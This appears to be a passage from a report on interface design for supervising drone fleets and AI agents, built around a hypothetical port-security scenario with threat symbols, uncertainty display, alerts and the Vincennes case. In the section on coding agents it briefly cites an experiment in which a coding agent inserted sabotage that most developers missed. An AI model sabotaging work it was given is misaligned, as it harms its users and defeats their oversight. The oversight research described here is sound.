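The pilots also worked differently as the number of drones grew. With five, they had time to improve routes and choose which building to finish first. With 15, they mostly left the drones alone and handled only exceptions, such as a lost signal or a collision warning. One said that with a large fleet the priority was keeping everyone safe, which left little attention for strategy. Another, who repeatedly ran through a mental checklist of coverage, audio warnings and batteries, said, "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator."

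Handling only exceptions can be a sensible way to run a large fleet, but the operator then depends on the software to detect every exception. If a drone drifts off course without triggering an alert, an operator who has stopped looking at individual drones is unlikely to notice.

Before the main study, Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6. From trial sessions and the planned rate of faults, they expected each drone to need attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, and they divided the first figure by the second. The interval includes the interaction, so there is no need to add one to the result. The calculation leaves out waiting, and pilots' awareness of drone status had already fallen by about a quarter at 10 drones. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper limit and regard 5 to 10 as the practical range. The limit can't be placed more exactly from this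 study, which had six pilots and tested no fleet sizes between 5 and 10.

A designer also cannot use fan-out to choose between fifteen drones, which gave the best coverage, and five, which gave the best awareness of each drone. Nehme and Cummings pointed out that the fan-out equations contain no measure of how well the whole mission goes. They describe an alternative that looks for the range of fleet sizes with the lowest combined cost of missed targets and vehicle operation. To use it for the port, somebody in authority would have to set a cost for leaving a jetty unwatched.

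### When the number of drones changes

Fleets rarely stay the same size for a whole shift. At the port, drones leave to charge and come back, and one may fail. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether such changes affect the operator. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of coloured drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

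In the first study, with 16 people, the flock held between 4 and 20 drones and grew or shrank by two at a time. The researchers compared each workload rating with ratings for the same number of drones when that number had not just changed. After a small increase, workload was the same or lower. After a small decrease, it was the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. Accuracy hardly changed.

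The second study, with 18 people, used flocks of 8 to 24 drones and jumps of up to 16. The effects on workload faded as the jumps grew and disappeared for jumps of eight drones or more. Hunt and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline. Their explanation is that a large jump startles people into starting afresh. Another possible explanation for the small changes is that people who rate clips one after another stay close to their previous answer. This time, accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

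The effects were modest, and spotting a missing drone in a short clip is very different from supervising a patrol. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring. Designers could bring drones back from charging one or two at a time where possible. Testers should also include changes in fleet size, because a test with a constant eight drones would miss the accuracy lost after a sudden increase.

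### Why 100 and "5 to 10" can both be right

The OFFSET and FleetScape vehicle counts are not directly comparable, because OFFSET commanders supervised groups of vehicles while FleetScape pilots supervised drones one by one. On the day of the VIP visit, OFFSET's opening plan for 91 vehicles consisted of eight plays. The commander could follow eight groups, each with one job, while software decided where each vehicle went. Some FleetScape pilots asked for a way to group their drones by building. OFFSET commanders also struggled when they had to pick out single vehicles.

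The tasks also made different demands on the operator. When a simulated enemy disabled an OFFSET robot, the robot went back by itself, and the mission could continue despite many such losses. An extra robot could join an existing group and needed almost no extra attention. In FleetScape, a drone without GPS stayed where it was until the pilot rescued it, so each extra drone gave the pilot more work.

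The two studies also defined success differently. Adams and colleagues asked whether the commander could complete the mission with a manageable workload, while Xu and colleagues asked whether the pilot knew the state of each drone. An OFFSET commander might have scored poorly on FleetScape's questions and still completed the mission.

The port is closer to FleetScape. Each drone watches a sector alone, so losing one opens a gap. On a quiet night, the operator could call a single play for all eight drones, but when track 27 appears, the operator has to make a decision about drone 4. The fleet size has to suit both situations. The drones' jobs are also linked. Sending drone 4 away means moving drone 6, so one interaction can create another. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that their work on robot teams assumes independent tasks, and the fan-out estimate has the same weakness.

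Adding a second operator is an obvious remedy, but it can create extra work. When the two OFFSET commanders divided the town between them, the one wearing sensors was not overloaded and said the work was easier. The other felt busier, having to talk more and work out which commander had caused events near the boundary.

### Why the estimate fits software agents poorly

Neglect time, or how long an operator can safely ignore a machine, makes sense for a drone because its performance declines in measurable ways, as when its picture goes out of date or its battery drains. A software agent can go wrong in its first minute and keep producing work that looks tidy for an hour, so the operator learns how long it was safe to ignore the agent only after checking the result.

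Interaction time is just as hard to measure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use coding agents, found that developers start overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the task, and continue through repeated checks, so there is no single interaction to time. The time spent checking also depends on how much the agent produces. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite measurements in which coding agents generated text at least six times as fast as an average adult reads.

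Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four at a time, and three was the most common number. One sent small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud, which fits the OFFSET pattern that the number can be high when the jobs are simple and separate. More often the jobs depend on one another. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may need work that another has not finished, so the developer has to supervise these dependencies as well as the agents.

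The researchers then built a dashboard that helps developers divide up the work, see which agent needs input and recover the context of each task. In an experiment with 16 developers, it raised the rate of completed tasks by 63%, and people supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. It did not significantly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting an agent, so there is no good evidence that it increased the number of agents they could supervise well enough to correct. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Those developers could have had enough time to keep up with their agents and still missed the sabotage.

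For software agents, adding up the checking time is more useful than counting the agents. Suppose the port's planning agent makes a proposal every three minutes and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge it, which takes 17% of the operator's time. The eight drones already take 89%, so the total is 106%, before any waiting. The planning agent might offset this time by reducing the attention each drone needs, but the team would have to measure that. If it doesn't, the operator will probably make up the difference by accepting proposals without checking them.

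## Drawing the map and presenting threats

The operator at the port has a half-minute margin for sending drone 4, which leaves time for little more than a glance at track 27's position, course and supposed identity. The display must also show how far to trust this information, because a symbol looks equally definite whether a camera identified the boat a second ago or software guessed its identity an hour ago.

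### Symbols and layers

Standard symbols let an operator read a map that another unit has prepared. The United States publishes its symbols as MIL-STD-2525, and NATO publishes a closely related set as APP-6. In both, the symbol's outline, called the frame, shows the object's identity. Hostile frames are red diamonds, neutral frames are green squares, and unknown frames are yellow with four lobes. Friendly frames are blue, and either rectangular or round depending on the type of object. An icon inside the frame shows what the object is, such as a helicopter or a patrol boat, and marks around it can add its heading, speed or name. Because both shape and colour show identity, a colour-blind operator can still tell a hostile track from a neutral one.

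Track 27 would start with a yellow frame, which marks its identity as unknown. The standards also allow dashed frames, but these can mean either a tentative identity, such as "suspect", or a planned position, so a design team that wants to show where an identity came from will need an additional mark.

The standards don't specify how much to show at once. Designers usually divide the map into layers that the operator can add or remove. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype for US Navy ships that works this way. Its base map has muted colours, so the tracks stand out. Officers can add terrain, roads, air corridors, each track's past course and lines showing its speed. The other displays sit beside the map, so they never cover a track.

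A control that removes clutter can also remove something the operator needs. Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, point out that flexible displays help only if users understand how to fit them to the task. Designers can prepare a set of layers for each kind of decision, so that the port's operator can choose "identify a boat" instead of working through twenty checkboxes. They can also show how many scheduled vessels the map is hiding, since a label such as "14 vessels hidden" takes up little space. The software should also show a hidden ferry again when it leaves its usual lane.

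### Flat or three-dimensional

Many people who see a realistic three-dimensional map want one. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the attraction of such technology the "cool factor". Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, coined the term "naive realism" for misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. In studies for the US Navy, they repeatedly found that users preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse.

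Part of the problem is that depths in a perspective view shrink with distance much faster than widths do, but people tend to assume that both shrink at the same rate. They therefore underestimate distances, and the error grows towards the back of the scene. Smallman and St. John report that 71% of the line drawings in a large sample from psychology students contained this mistake. People seldom notice it in daily life because it is negligible within arm's reach.

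Realistic icons cause problems too. Users preferred miniature ships and aircraft to abstract military symbols, but identified the symbols better in tests of naming, memory and visual search. Real aircraft look much alike, while military symbols are designed to be easy to tell apart. A tilted picture of an aircraft is also ambiguous. In one of Smallman and St. John's examples, two aircraft appear to be flying in the same direction, but one is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east. In their group's work, users performed well with simplified icons that exaggerate the distinguishing features, and liked them.

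Three-dimensional views are better for some tasks. *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain* (St. John, Oonk and Cowen, 2000) compared three pictures of the same 7-by-9-mile area: a shaded view from a 45-degree angle, a shaded view from straight above, and a flat contour map with lines coloured by height.

| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what someone standing at the centre would see | 18 | Faster with both shaded views than with the contour map |
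| Judge whether one point is visible from another | 27 | Faster with the 45-degree view than with the contour map, with no significant difference in accuracy |
| Judge which of two points is higher | 27 | More accurate with the contour map, with no significant difference in speed |

The contour map's advantage in the last task came largely from its colours, which let participants compare the nearest lines without judging any heights by eye. By the same reasoning, a display should show the value of any height or distance the operator needs. St. John and colleagues acknowledged that the differences were less dramatic than in their earlier experiment with simple blocks. *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays* (Tory, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2006) supports the general pattern. It found that three-dimensional displays can work very well for approximate positioning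 if they include cues such as shadows, but are mostly ineffective for precise positioning.

The port's main map should be flat, because the operator has to judge which drone is nearer and how far the boat is from the jetty. A three-dimensional view would be useful for checking whether a crane blocks a camera's line of sight. FleetScape, the console for supervising inspection drones, gives its operators both kinds of view.

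### Tracks that are old or inexact

A track's position is an estimate that was best at the moment of the last detection. A simple formula gives the greatest distance the boat could now be from that position:

radius = sensor error + top speed × time since last detection

Suppose the radar last detected track 27 3.6 kilometres from the fuel jetty, moving at 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots. The radar is accurate to 30 metres, and the boat could reach 15 metres per second.

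- After 3 seconds: 30 + (15 × 3) = 75 metres
- After 30 seconds: 30 + (15 × 30) = 480 metres
- After 2 minutes: 30 + (15 × 120) = 1,830 metres

After two minutes without a detection, the boat could already be halfway to the jetty. A sharp symbol at the last known position would hide this. Moving the symbol along the boat's old course would be worse, because it would look like live tracking.

The port's map could instead leave the symbol where the radar last detected the boat, fade it, and show the time since that detection beside it. It could also draw the growing circle, which marks the farthest the boat could have travelled since then. A dozen of these circles would cover the harbour, so the software could draw them only for boats that might reach something important.

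Uncertainty about an object's identity is harder to draw because it has no natural scale on a map. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) summarises an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people judged whether an object was hostile or friendly. The icons were a skull and crossbones for hostile and a dove for friendly. One display degraded the icon to show uncertainty, another printed a probability beside an intact icon, and a third did both. People identified objects better with the degraded icons alone than with either display that included probabilities.

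This may be because people misread probabilities near the ends of the scale. They tend to give too little weight to a rise from 95% to 99%, which changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1, whereas a rise from 50% to 55% changes them only from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. If the port's software labels 100 boats "fishing boat" with a well-founded confidence of 95% in each, about five of the labels will be wrong, compared with about one at 99%.

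Maria Riveiro and colleagues tested a prototype for identifying threats in air traffic. Red circles showed how uncertain a track's position was, and the thickness of a yellow line showed how uncertain the sensor data were. According to Cha and colleagues, people who saw these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. In a related study by Riveiro's team, operators trusted the system more when a graphic showed how likely its suggested identity was to be correct.

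Cha and colleagues' summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects in these studies. Reaching an identification in fewer attempts doesn't guarantee that it is correct, and more trust is an improvement only when the suggestions are reliable. Even when faint, the skull and dove icons looked nothing alike, an advantage few real displays share. A blurred fishing boat, for example, could easily pass for a blurred patrol boat.

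Bisantz later concluded that people sort uncertainty into a few categories, whether the display uses words or graphics. The port could use three, such as "confirmed", "probable" and "guess", each with its own frame and a short reason. Because these categories describe the boat, an agent's confidence in its own plan needs a separate display. Otherwise, the operator may take high confidence in the plan as evidence that the boat is hostile.

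### What a sensor detected and what an agent inferred

A "guess" might come from the operator, another ship or an agent, and the operator should treat each differently. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a hypothetical case, "Nothing to declare", in which an agent maintains the common operational picture for a group of warships using radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and reports from allies. When one watch officer relieves another, the new officer inherits an up-to-date picture, but it includes inferences the agent made from earlier observations, and nothing distinguishes these inferences from the observations.

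The relieving officer therefore can't judge how reliable the picture is. The previous officer might have remembered that a "merchant ship" was only the agent's guess, but that knowledge is lost at handover. Routine checks won't catch the problem either, because the software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the agent as testers approved it, but would also remove the continuity that makes it useful.

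In another hypothetical case from the same work, the agent decides which sensors to query based on where it thinks the picture has gaps. Together, the two cases can leave an agent's inference untested. Suppose the port's planning agent infers at 02:00 that track 27 is a fishing boat because it came from the direction of the fishing grounds. The agent then sends the drones to look at other boats, so no camera checks the inference. When the morning operator arrives, the label is four hours old and nothing has contradicted it, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

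The agent may also reuse its own conclusion as evidence. If it classes a second boat as a fishing boat because the boat is travelling with track 27, the map will show two fishing boat labels that appear to support each other, even though both depend on the agent's guess about track 27.

To prevent this, the system has to store the source, time and type of each piece of information, not just of each track. For track 27, the position might be an observation and the identity an inference. The port's map could use a solid frame for an identity that a camera or a person has confirmed and a clearly different one for an identity that the agent inferred. Selecting the boat would show the facts used to make the inference. If one of those facts proved wrong, the software could mark every conclusion that depended on it. Inferences should also expire unless new evidence renews them.

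Even an observation involves some interpretation, since software has to group radar returns into objects. Patriot missile batteries operating close together, for instance, have produced false targets on their operators' screens. The label should therefore specify the sensor, as in "radar only" or "radar and camera", rather than just "observed".

At handover, the new operator needs a short list of unconfirmed inferences, with the most consequential first. A list of changes would also help. Smallman and St. John tested a tool that automatically collected important changes into a table beside the map. It cut response times by up to 80% and reduced the rate of missed changes to zero. A high-speed replay of events, which many participants had expected to be useful, worked less well than no tool because people missed new changes while using it. The port should therefore not expect a replay of the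 night to prepare the morning operator.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and was climbing along a civil air route. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship.

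The ship's combat system, Aegis, had the correct altitude, and its recordings show a steady climb. But the large screens that the captain and senior officers watched showed aircraft as symbols on a flat map, without their altitude. The altitude appeared as a number on a small separate readout, among other figures for the selected track. The readout did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, somebody had to read the number, wait, and compare it with a second reading.

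The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put most of the blame on people. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and supplied accurate data. It attributed the crew's errors to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. An operator probably misidentified the airliner because he had left his equipment set to receive signals from Bandar Abbas after the airliner departed, and it picked up a military transponder signal from an aircraft on the ground there.

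The criticism of the display was milder. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the main findings but recommended further work on the screens, including a way to show altitude on the large ones.

Human error and display design are hard to separate completely here. The correct altitude was available, so misreporting it was a human error, but the display left the crew to work out the trend from memory during a battle. A better altitude display might still not have saved the flight, because the crew also had the false military signal, the aircraft's course towards the ship, and unanswered radio warnings. Someone who already believed an attack was under way could have explained away a climb.

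### The Navy's decision aids

The Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first tested experienced officers on existing displays in simulated missions. Morrison and colleagues report that officers confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a track regardless of new information.

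In an analysis of how officers assessed a situation, 87% of the exchanges involved matching events to a familiar pattern, and 12% involved building a story to explain something new. The designers therefore wanted displays that made patterns easy to recognise but also helped officers question one that didn't fit. They left the decisions to the officers and concentrated on presenting data the ship already had.

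Rings on the map showed the range of the ship's weapons and those of a possible attacker. Since a ring on a flat map leaves out height, a second display plotted the selected aircraft's past path by altitude and distance from the ship, along with the reach of both sides' weapons. Officers could see at a glance whether the aircraft was climbing and whether either side could fire on the other. An arrow beside the altitude figure also showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending.

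A ring depends on how the software has identified the aircraft. If the software misidentifies an airliner as a fighter, it will draw a fighter's ring around it, and the mistake will look like a measurement. The port should draw a ring around an unknown boat only to show something it can measure, such as how far the boat could travel in the next minute.

A row of buttons ranked the tracks by priority, with the highest on the left. Each button showed the track's identity and movement, so officers could monitor the most critical tracks without selecting them. When priorities changed, the buttons moved, which drew attention to the change and made officers less likely to fixate on one track. The ranking rule was fairly simple, which helps supervision because an operator who understands it can notice when it produces an odd result.

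A timeline showed the planned responses to a track and when to carry out each one. It also showed which responses the crew had already completed, so officers did not have to remember them. A timeline like this is valuable in a real attack, but it could also lead a crew to keep following the planned responses after a track has been misidentified.

The display most directly relevant to mistaken identity listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, and officers could then send a friendly aircraft to look.

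Eight expert Navy teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested an early version in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time.

With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early in the scenario, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and exchanged significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype 66% of the time on average.

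The results support the package as a whole, not any single display, because the researchers could not measure the parts separately. Unlike the later version, the tested one had no map of its own and included coloured squares showing how well a track matched known threats. The designers removed the squares because officers disliked them and didn't use them as intended. None of the three measures counts attacks on harmless aircraft, the kind of error that prompted the programme.

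Recent proposals for AI agents bring back the list of evidence. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* describes a system that would attach a chain of evidence to each threat estimate. The paper suggests measuring the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain back to their sources. The system has no prototype yet. A complete chain would let an operator check a recommendation, but the conclusion drawn from it could still be wrong.

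### Track 27 on two displays

The port's designers could present track 27 as a single threat score or as a list of evidence. Suppose the score adds points for five warning signs, up to a maximum of 100:

| Warning sign | Maximum points | Track 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Course leads to the fuel jetty | 30 | 30 |
| No identification signal of the kind larger ships broadcast | 20 | 20 |
| Not on tonight's schedule | 20 | 20 |
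| Speed above 15 knots | 10 | 10 |
| Suspicious behaviour on camera | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** |

The first version of the display shows only "Track 27: 80, high threat". The operator can read it in a second and compare it with the scores of other boats. But the 80 includes zero points for camera evidence because no camera has been pointed at the boat. If drone 4 arrived and filmed a family fishing, camera evidence would still add zero points and the score would remain 80. A better formula could subtract points for harmless behaviour, but the operator still couldn't tell from one number whether the evidence was mixed or missing.

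The score may also count nearly the same fact twice. Scheduled vessels are mostly larger ships that broadcast an identification signal, so a small private boat will often get both sets of 20 points just because it is small.

The second version lists the evidence:

| Suggests a threat | Suggests a harmless boat | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Course leads to the fuel jetty (radar, 2 seconds ago) | The same course leads to a fishing harbour beyond the jetty | What the boat looks like, because no camera has viewed it |
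| Speed is 19 knots (radar, 2 seconds ago) | Fishing boats often return at this hour | Whether the crew would answer the radio, because nobody has called |
| No identification signal | Small boats here do not have to broadcast one | |
| Not on tonight's schedule | | |

The operator can now see that the case for a threat is weaker than 80 suggests, and that a camera or a radio call could settle much of the doubt. But the list doesn't show how much each item matters. Four items against three looks like a narrow majority, though one clear camera image could outweigh them all. The operator could also easily miss that course and speed come from the same radar track, so both could be wrong if the radar has confused two boats.

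Reading the list also takes time. At two seconds per item, reading all nine items would take 18 of the 30 seconds the operator has to send drone 4. Cummings and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Military personnel who assigned missiles to missions generally agreed that a detailed display caused too much work, but felt that a graphical summary gave them too little detail to understand the problem.

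The port can use each format for a different purpose. It could rank the boats by the time each would take to reach something important, which the operator can check on the map more easily than a threat score. When the operator selects track 27, the first line should be the unknown that matters most to the next decision: "No camera has viewed this boat. Drone 4 can arrive in two minutes." The rest of the evidence can go below, because the operator can send a drone to look before deciding whether the boat is hostile.

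## Showing task status and raising alerts

Sending drone 4 to look at track 27 also changes what other drones have to do, and the task display has to show those changes. It should show which agent is doing what, whether each job is on time, which jobs are stuck and why, and what needs the operator's attention next. A list of eight drones marked "active" covers only the first of these.

### Status boards, timelines and task queues

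Most task displays use one of three layouts, or a mixture.

| Layout | One row for each | Easy to see at the port | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status board | Agent | Drone 6 is moving and has no faults | Nobody is covering the ferry terminal |
| Timeline | Agent, with time running across | Drone 5 leaves the jetty a minute before track 27 arrives | Why drone 6 is running late |
| Task queue | Job, with the most urgent first | Identifying track 27 comes before a routine check of the pier | Drone 2 has nothing to do |

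A status board grows with the number of drones, while a queue grows only with the number of jobs. A queue therefore suits an operator who assigns jobs to groups of agents, and a board suits one who supervises agents individually. The port needs some of both, and selecting drone 5 in either display should highlight it in the other and on the map.

The US Air Force's IMPACT control station, on which one operator defends a base with air, ground and sea vehicles, has a task queue called the Task Manager. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how it worked and what its users thought of it. Each task was an icon showing the type of job, and the icons sat in rows by priority. A circle around the icon showed whose task it was: solid for the operator's own, dotted for a teammate's, and dots and dashes for a shared one. Clicking the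 icon opened a window with the chat message that had prompted the task, the task's age, its subtasks and which of them were complete. The operator could also hand a subtask to a teammate in this window.

Twenty-four people tried it in a simulated base defence, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 4.46 for putting tasks in a suitable order, 4.42 for making the next steps clear and 4.04 for intuitive icons. In their comments, they still wanted to see a task's progress without opening a window, tell which vehicle manoeuvres belonged to which task, and see at a glance how the work was divided. These comments were more useful than the ratings, which would have given a designer little reason to change anything.

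In the redesign, a bar under each icon has one section per subtask, which fills in when the subtask is complete. Each task has its own colour, which also marks the manoeuvres that serve it. Columns replace the circles. The "mine" and "shared" columns are always visible, and the operator can open others for teammates. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested this version when they described it.

An empty section of the bar could mean either that nobody has started the subtask or that an agent is stuck on it. The port's version could mark a stuck subtask and give the reason, such as "drone 6 waiting: crane in the way". The port's designers would also have to choose task colours carefully, because red, yellow, green and blue already show identity on the map.

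### Why people miss changes

People usually notice a change because movement or a flash catches their eye. If they are looking at another screen when it happens, they can find the change only by comparing the picture with their memory of it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such changes "change blindness." St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, explain that the comparison often fails because people remember few details of a scene and because objects on a busy map move in the meantime, so the viewer also has to work out which symbol is which.

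Operators can miss changes even on an uncrowded display. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) used a naval combat display with only eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more attempts to identify the object that had changed. St. John and Smallman report that, with about 50 aircraft on the screen and no aid, people missed 30% of significant changes while they were watching and as many as 48% of those that happened during an interruption.

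People can also look at a change without noticing it, because other work is taking up their attention. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) distinguishes these cases from changes that people never looked at. This matters for design because a flashing symbol can draw the operator's eyes to drone 5 but can't free the attention needed to understand what has happened to it.

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, recalling the task, finding what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. Much of the earlier research concerned tasks such as programming a video recorder, in which nothing changes while the person is away. The harbour, however, changes even while an operator at the port takes a two-minute phone call.

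### Testing aids for catching up

The table of recent changes, which the port's designers might use at handover, has had the most thorough testing. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, by St. John, Smallman and Manes, compared it with other aids. Thirty-five people each used one version of a simulated air defence display and had to report about 36 significant changes in each 15-minute scenario, with five interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes.

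| Aid | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 17 seconds to report a change seen live, and 23 seconds for one that happened during an interruption |
| Replay at 20 times normal speed | 22 and 32 seconds, with half the changes from interruptions never reported |
| Replay with red triangles on changed aircraft | Fewer misses than plain replay |
| Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
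| Table giving the time, aircraft and type of change | 1 and 10 seconds, with no misses |

The triangles marked which aircraft had changed but did not show how, so people often guessed. An alert that reads "Drone 5: attention" has the same weakness. People in the plain replay group used the replay about 31 times per scenario and did not use it less over the experiment, even though it slowed them down. Frequent use is therefore not reliable evidence that a feature helps.

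The table did much worse once people had other work to do. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, 51 students defending a simulated warship had to notice changes while also classifying aircraft, judging how soon each threat would arrive and firing missiles. Those with the table missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with the table more often looked at a change without registering it, rated the mental work higher (7.2 against 6.3 out of 10), and let more attackers hit the ship. They spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the table.

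Another 39 students used the same simulation but only had to spot changes. This time the table reduced both misses and workload. In each scenario, 25 of the 33 changes it listed were unimportant, whereas the table that St. John and colleagues tested listed only significant changes. But this clutter can't be the whole explanation, because the table still helped the students who had a single task. The port's operator has several tasks at once, so the warship result is the better guide. A shorter table with the most important changes first might work at the port, but the design team would have to test it during a full shift's work.

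Timelines are another way for operators to catch up after an interruption. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues showed past events as icons on a timeline, beside a small copy of the map. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. One version could also play back a chosen stretch of time. Nine students supervised four drones for 35 minutes and left the room six times, for about two minutes each. Those with a timeline reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one.

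With a timeline, the students tended to recover faster when the next decision was complicated. They tended to recover more slowly when it was simple, because they checked the history first even if the map already made the answer obvious. Several found the timeline cluttered. The students based their decisions on the threat and target icons, and used the drone status icons only to fill in the experimenters' event report. These results are only suggestive, because the study had nine people spread over three versions. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings later tested an event timeline with people supervising a simulated team of drone operators, and found that it made recovery faster and more accurate (*Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, 2014).

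The best place for new messages may depend on what the operator is doing. During normal monitoring, St. John and Smallman favour a table at the side, which keeps the map clear. But in their experiment on supervising a mission, people returning from an interruption did better when new messages appeared on the map. The port's console could show messages on the map for the first few seconds after the operator returns, then move them to the table.

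### Choosing when to alert

An alert needs a threshold, and false alarms multiply when the real event is rare. Suppose the port's radar follows 200 boats a night, of which two deserve a closer look. The software flags 95% of the boats that deserve a look and 5% of the others:

- Useful alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a night
- False alarms: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 a night

Software that sounds 95% accurate is therefore wrong in about five of every six alerts. A stricter threshold might flag 80% of the boats that matter and 1% of the rest, giving 1.6 useful alerts and 2 false alarms a night. Nearly half the alerts would be useful, but the software would miss a boat that matters once every two or three nights instead of once every ten.

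An operator who has found ten of the last twelve alerts false has good reason to answer the next one slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, but people also neglect displays for other reasons. *Supporting dynamic change detection* finds it unlikely that all the unimportant entries had taught the students to distrust the table, because they used it little from the start and their use didn't decline.

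Designers can avoid this problem by using both thresholds. The interface silently marks a boat on the map when it passes the lower threshold and plays a sound only when it passes the higher one. Designers can also base the threshold on consequences instead of readings. For example, a drone's battery at 20% needs no alert if a replacement drone is already on its way, but a battery at 40% may need an alert if the nearest replacement is ten minutes away.

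A flood of alarms is a danger even when every alarm is true. Cummings and colleagues describe the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a pump failed, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. Hundreds of alarms and warnings reached the operators in a very short time. None showed that the valve was stuck open, and no instrument showed how much coolant was left in the core. The operators settled on several wrong explanations and ignored information that didn't fit, and the core partly melted. They didn't have time to read every alarm, and the alarms did little to help them choose which to ignore.

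Grouping alerts that share a cause reduces the number an operator has to read. If the port's radio base station fails, each of the eight drones could raise separate alerts for frozen video, an old position, an unknown battery level, an unconfirmed task and an unwatched sector, for a total of 40. A grouped alert would read "Base station lost: no contact with 8 drones, fuel jetty unwatched". However, the group could hide a second fault, such as a motor on drone 3 that began failing just before the radio went down. The software should therefore group only the alerts that the shared cause explains and list any others separately.

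### Sound, sight and the right to interrupt

Operators can hear an alert while looking elsewhere, and it doesn't take their eyes off the map. But they can't reread a sound, and several sounds at once are hard to tell apart, so a spoken alert should also leave text on the screen. Pop-up windows cover the map, and St. John and Smallman report that people took 29% longer to find critical changes with circles drawn around changed aircraft than with a table. Vibrating vests and belts have also improved performance in some studies, according to *Eyes on the Mission*, but wearers can mistake where a vibration is or what it means.

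Designers must also decide which alerts may interrupt the operator. Cummings and colleagues describe four ways of timing an interruption that the researcher Daniel McFarlane identified.

| Timing | At the port | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: the alert breaks in at once | An unknown boat is nearing an unwatched jetty | People respond promptly but make more mistakes |
| Negotiated: the operator sees that something is waiting and chooses when to take it | The planning agent proposes new patrols for the next hour | The operator may keep putting it off |
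| Mediated: software picks the moment | A routine message waits until the operator has finished redirecting drone 4 | The software may misjudge how busy the operator is |
| Scheduled: news comes at fixed times | A battery summary every 15 minutes | News may be old when it arrives |

People generally performed best when they could negotiate interruptions, so the port could make this the default and reserve immediate interruptions for a short list of conditions. The person in charge of the port's security should set that list. If each agent's supplier decided what was urgent, every agent would probably be able to interrupt immediately.

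Such rules tend not to cover chat windows. Instant messaging was a main means of communication between US Navy ships in the 2003 Iraq war, and commanders had trouble picking out the important information. Even irrelevant scrolling text takes effort, because the reader has to decide whether to read it. People on a shared radio circuit can listen for a lull before speaking, but a planning agent that posts to a chat window will wait for one only if somebody builds that in.

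### Cues only for what the commander has missed

An alert about something the operator has already seen is a distraction. In two experiments at Texas A&M University, researchers tracked the commander's eyes to try to avoid such alerts. *Eyes on the Mission* compared visual cues with no cues, and *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* tested whether adding sound made the cues more effective.

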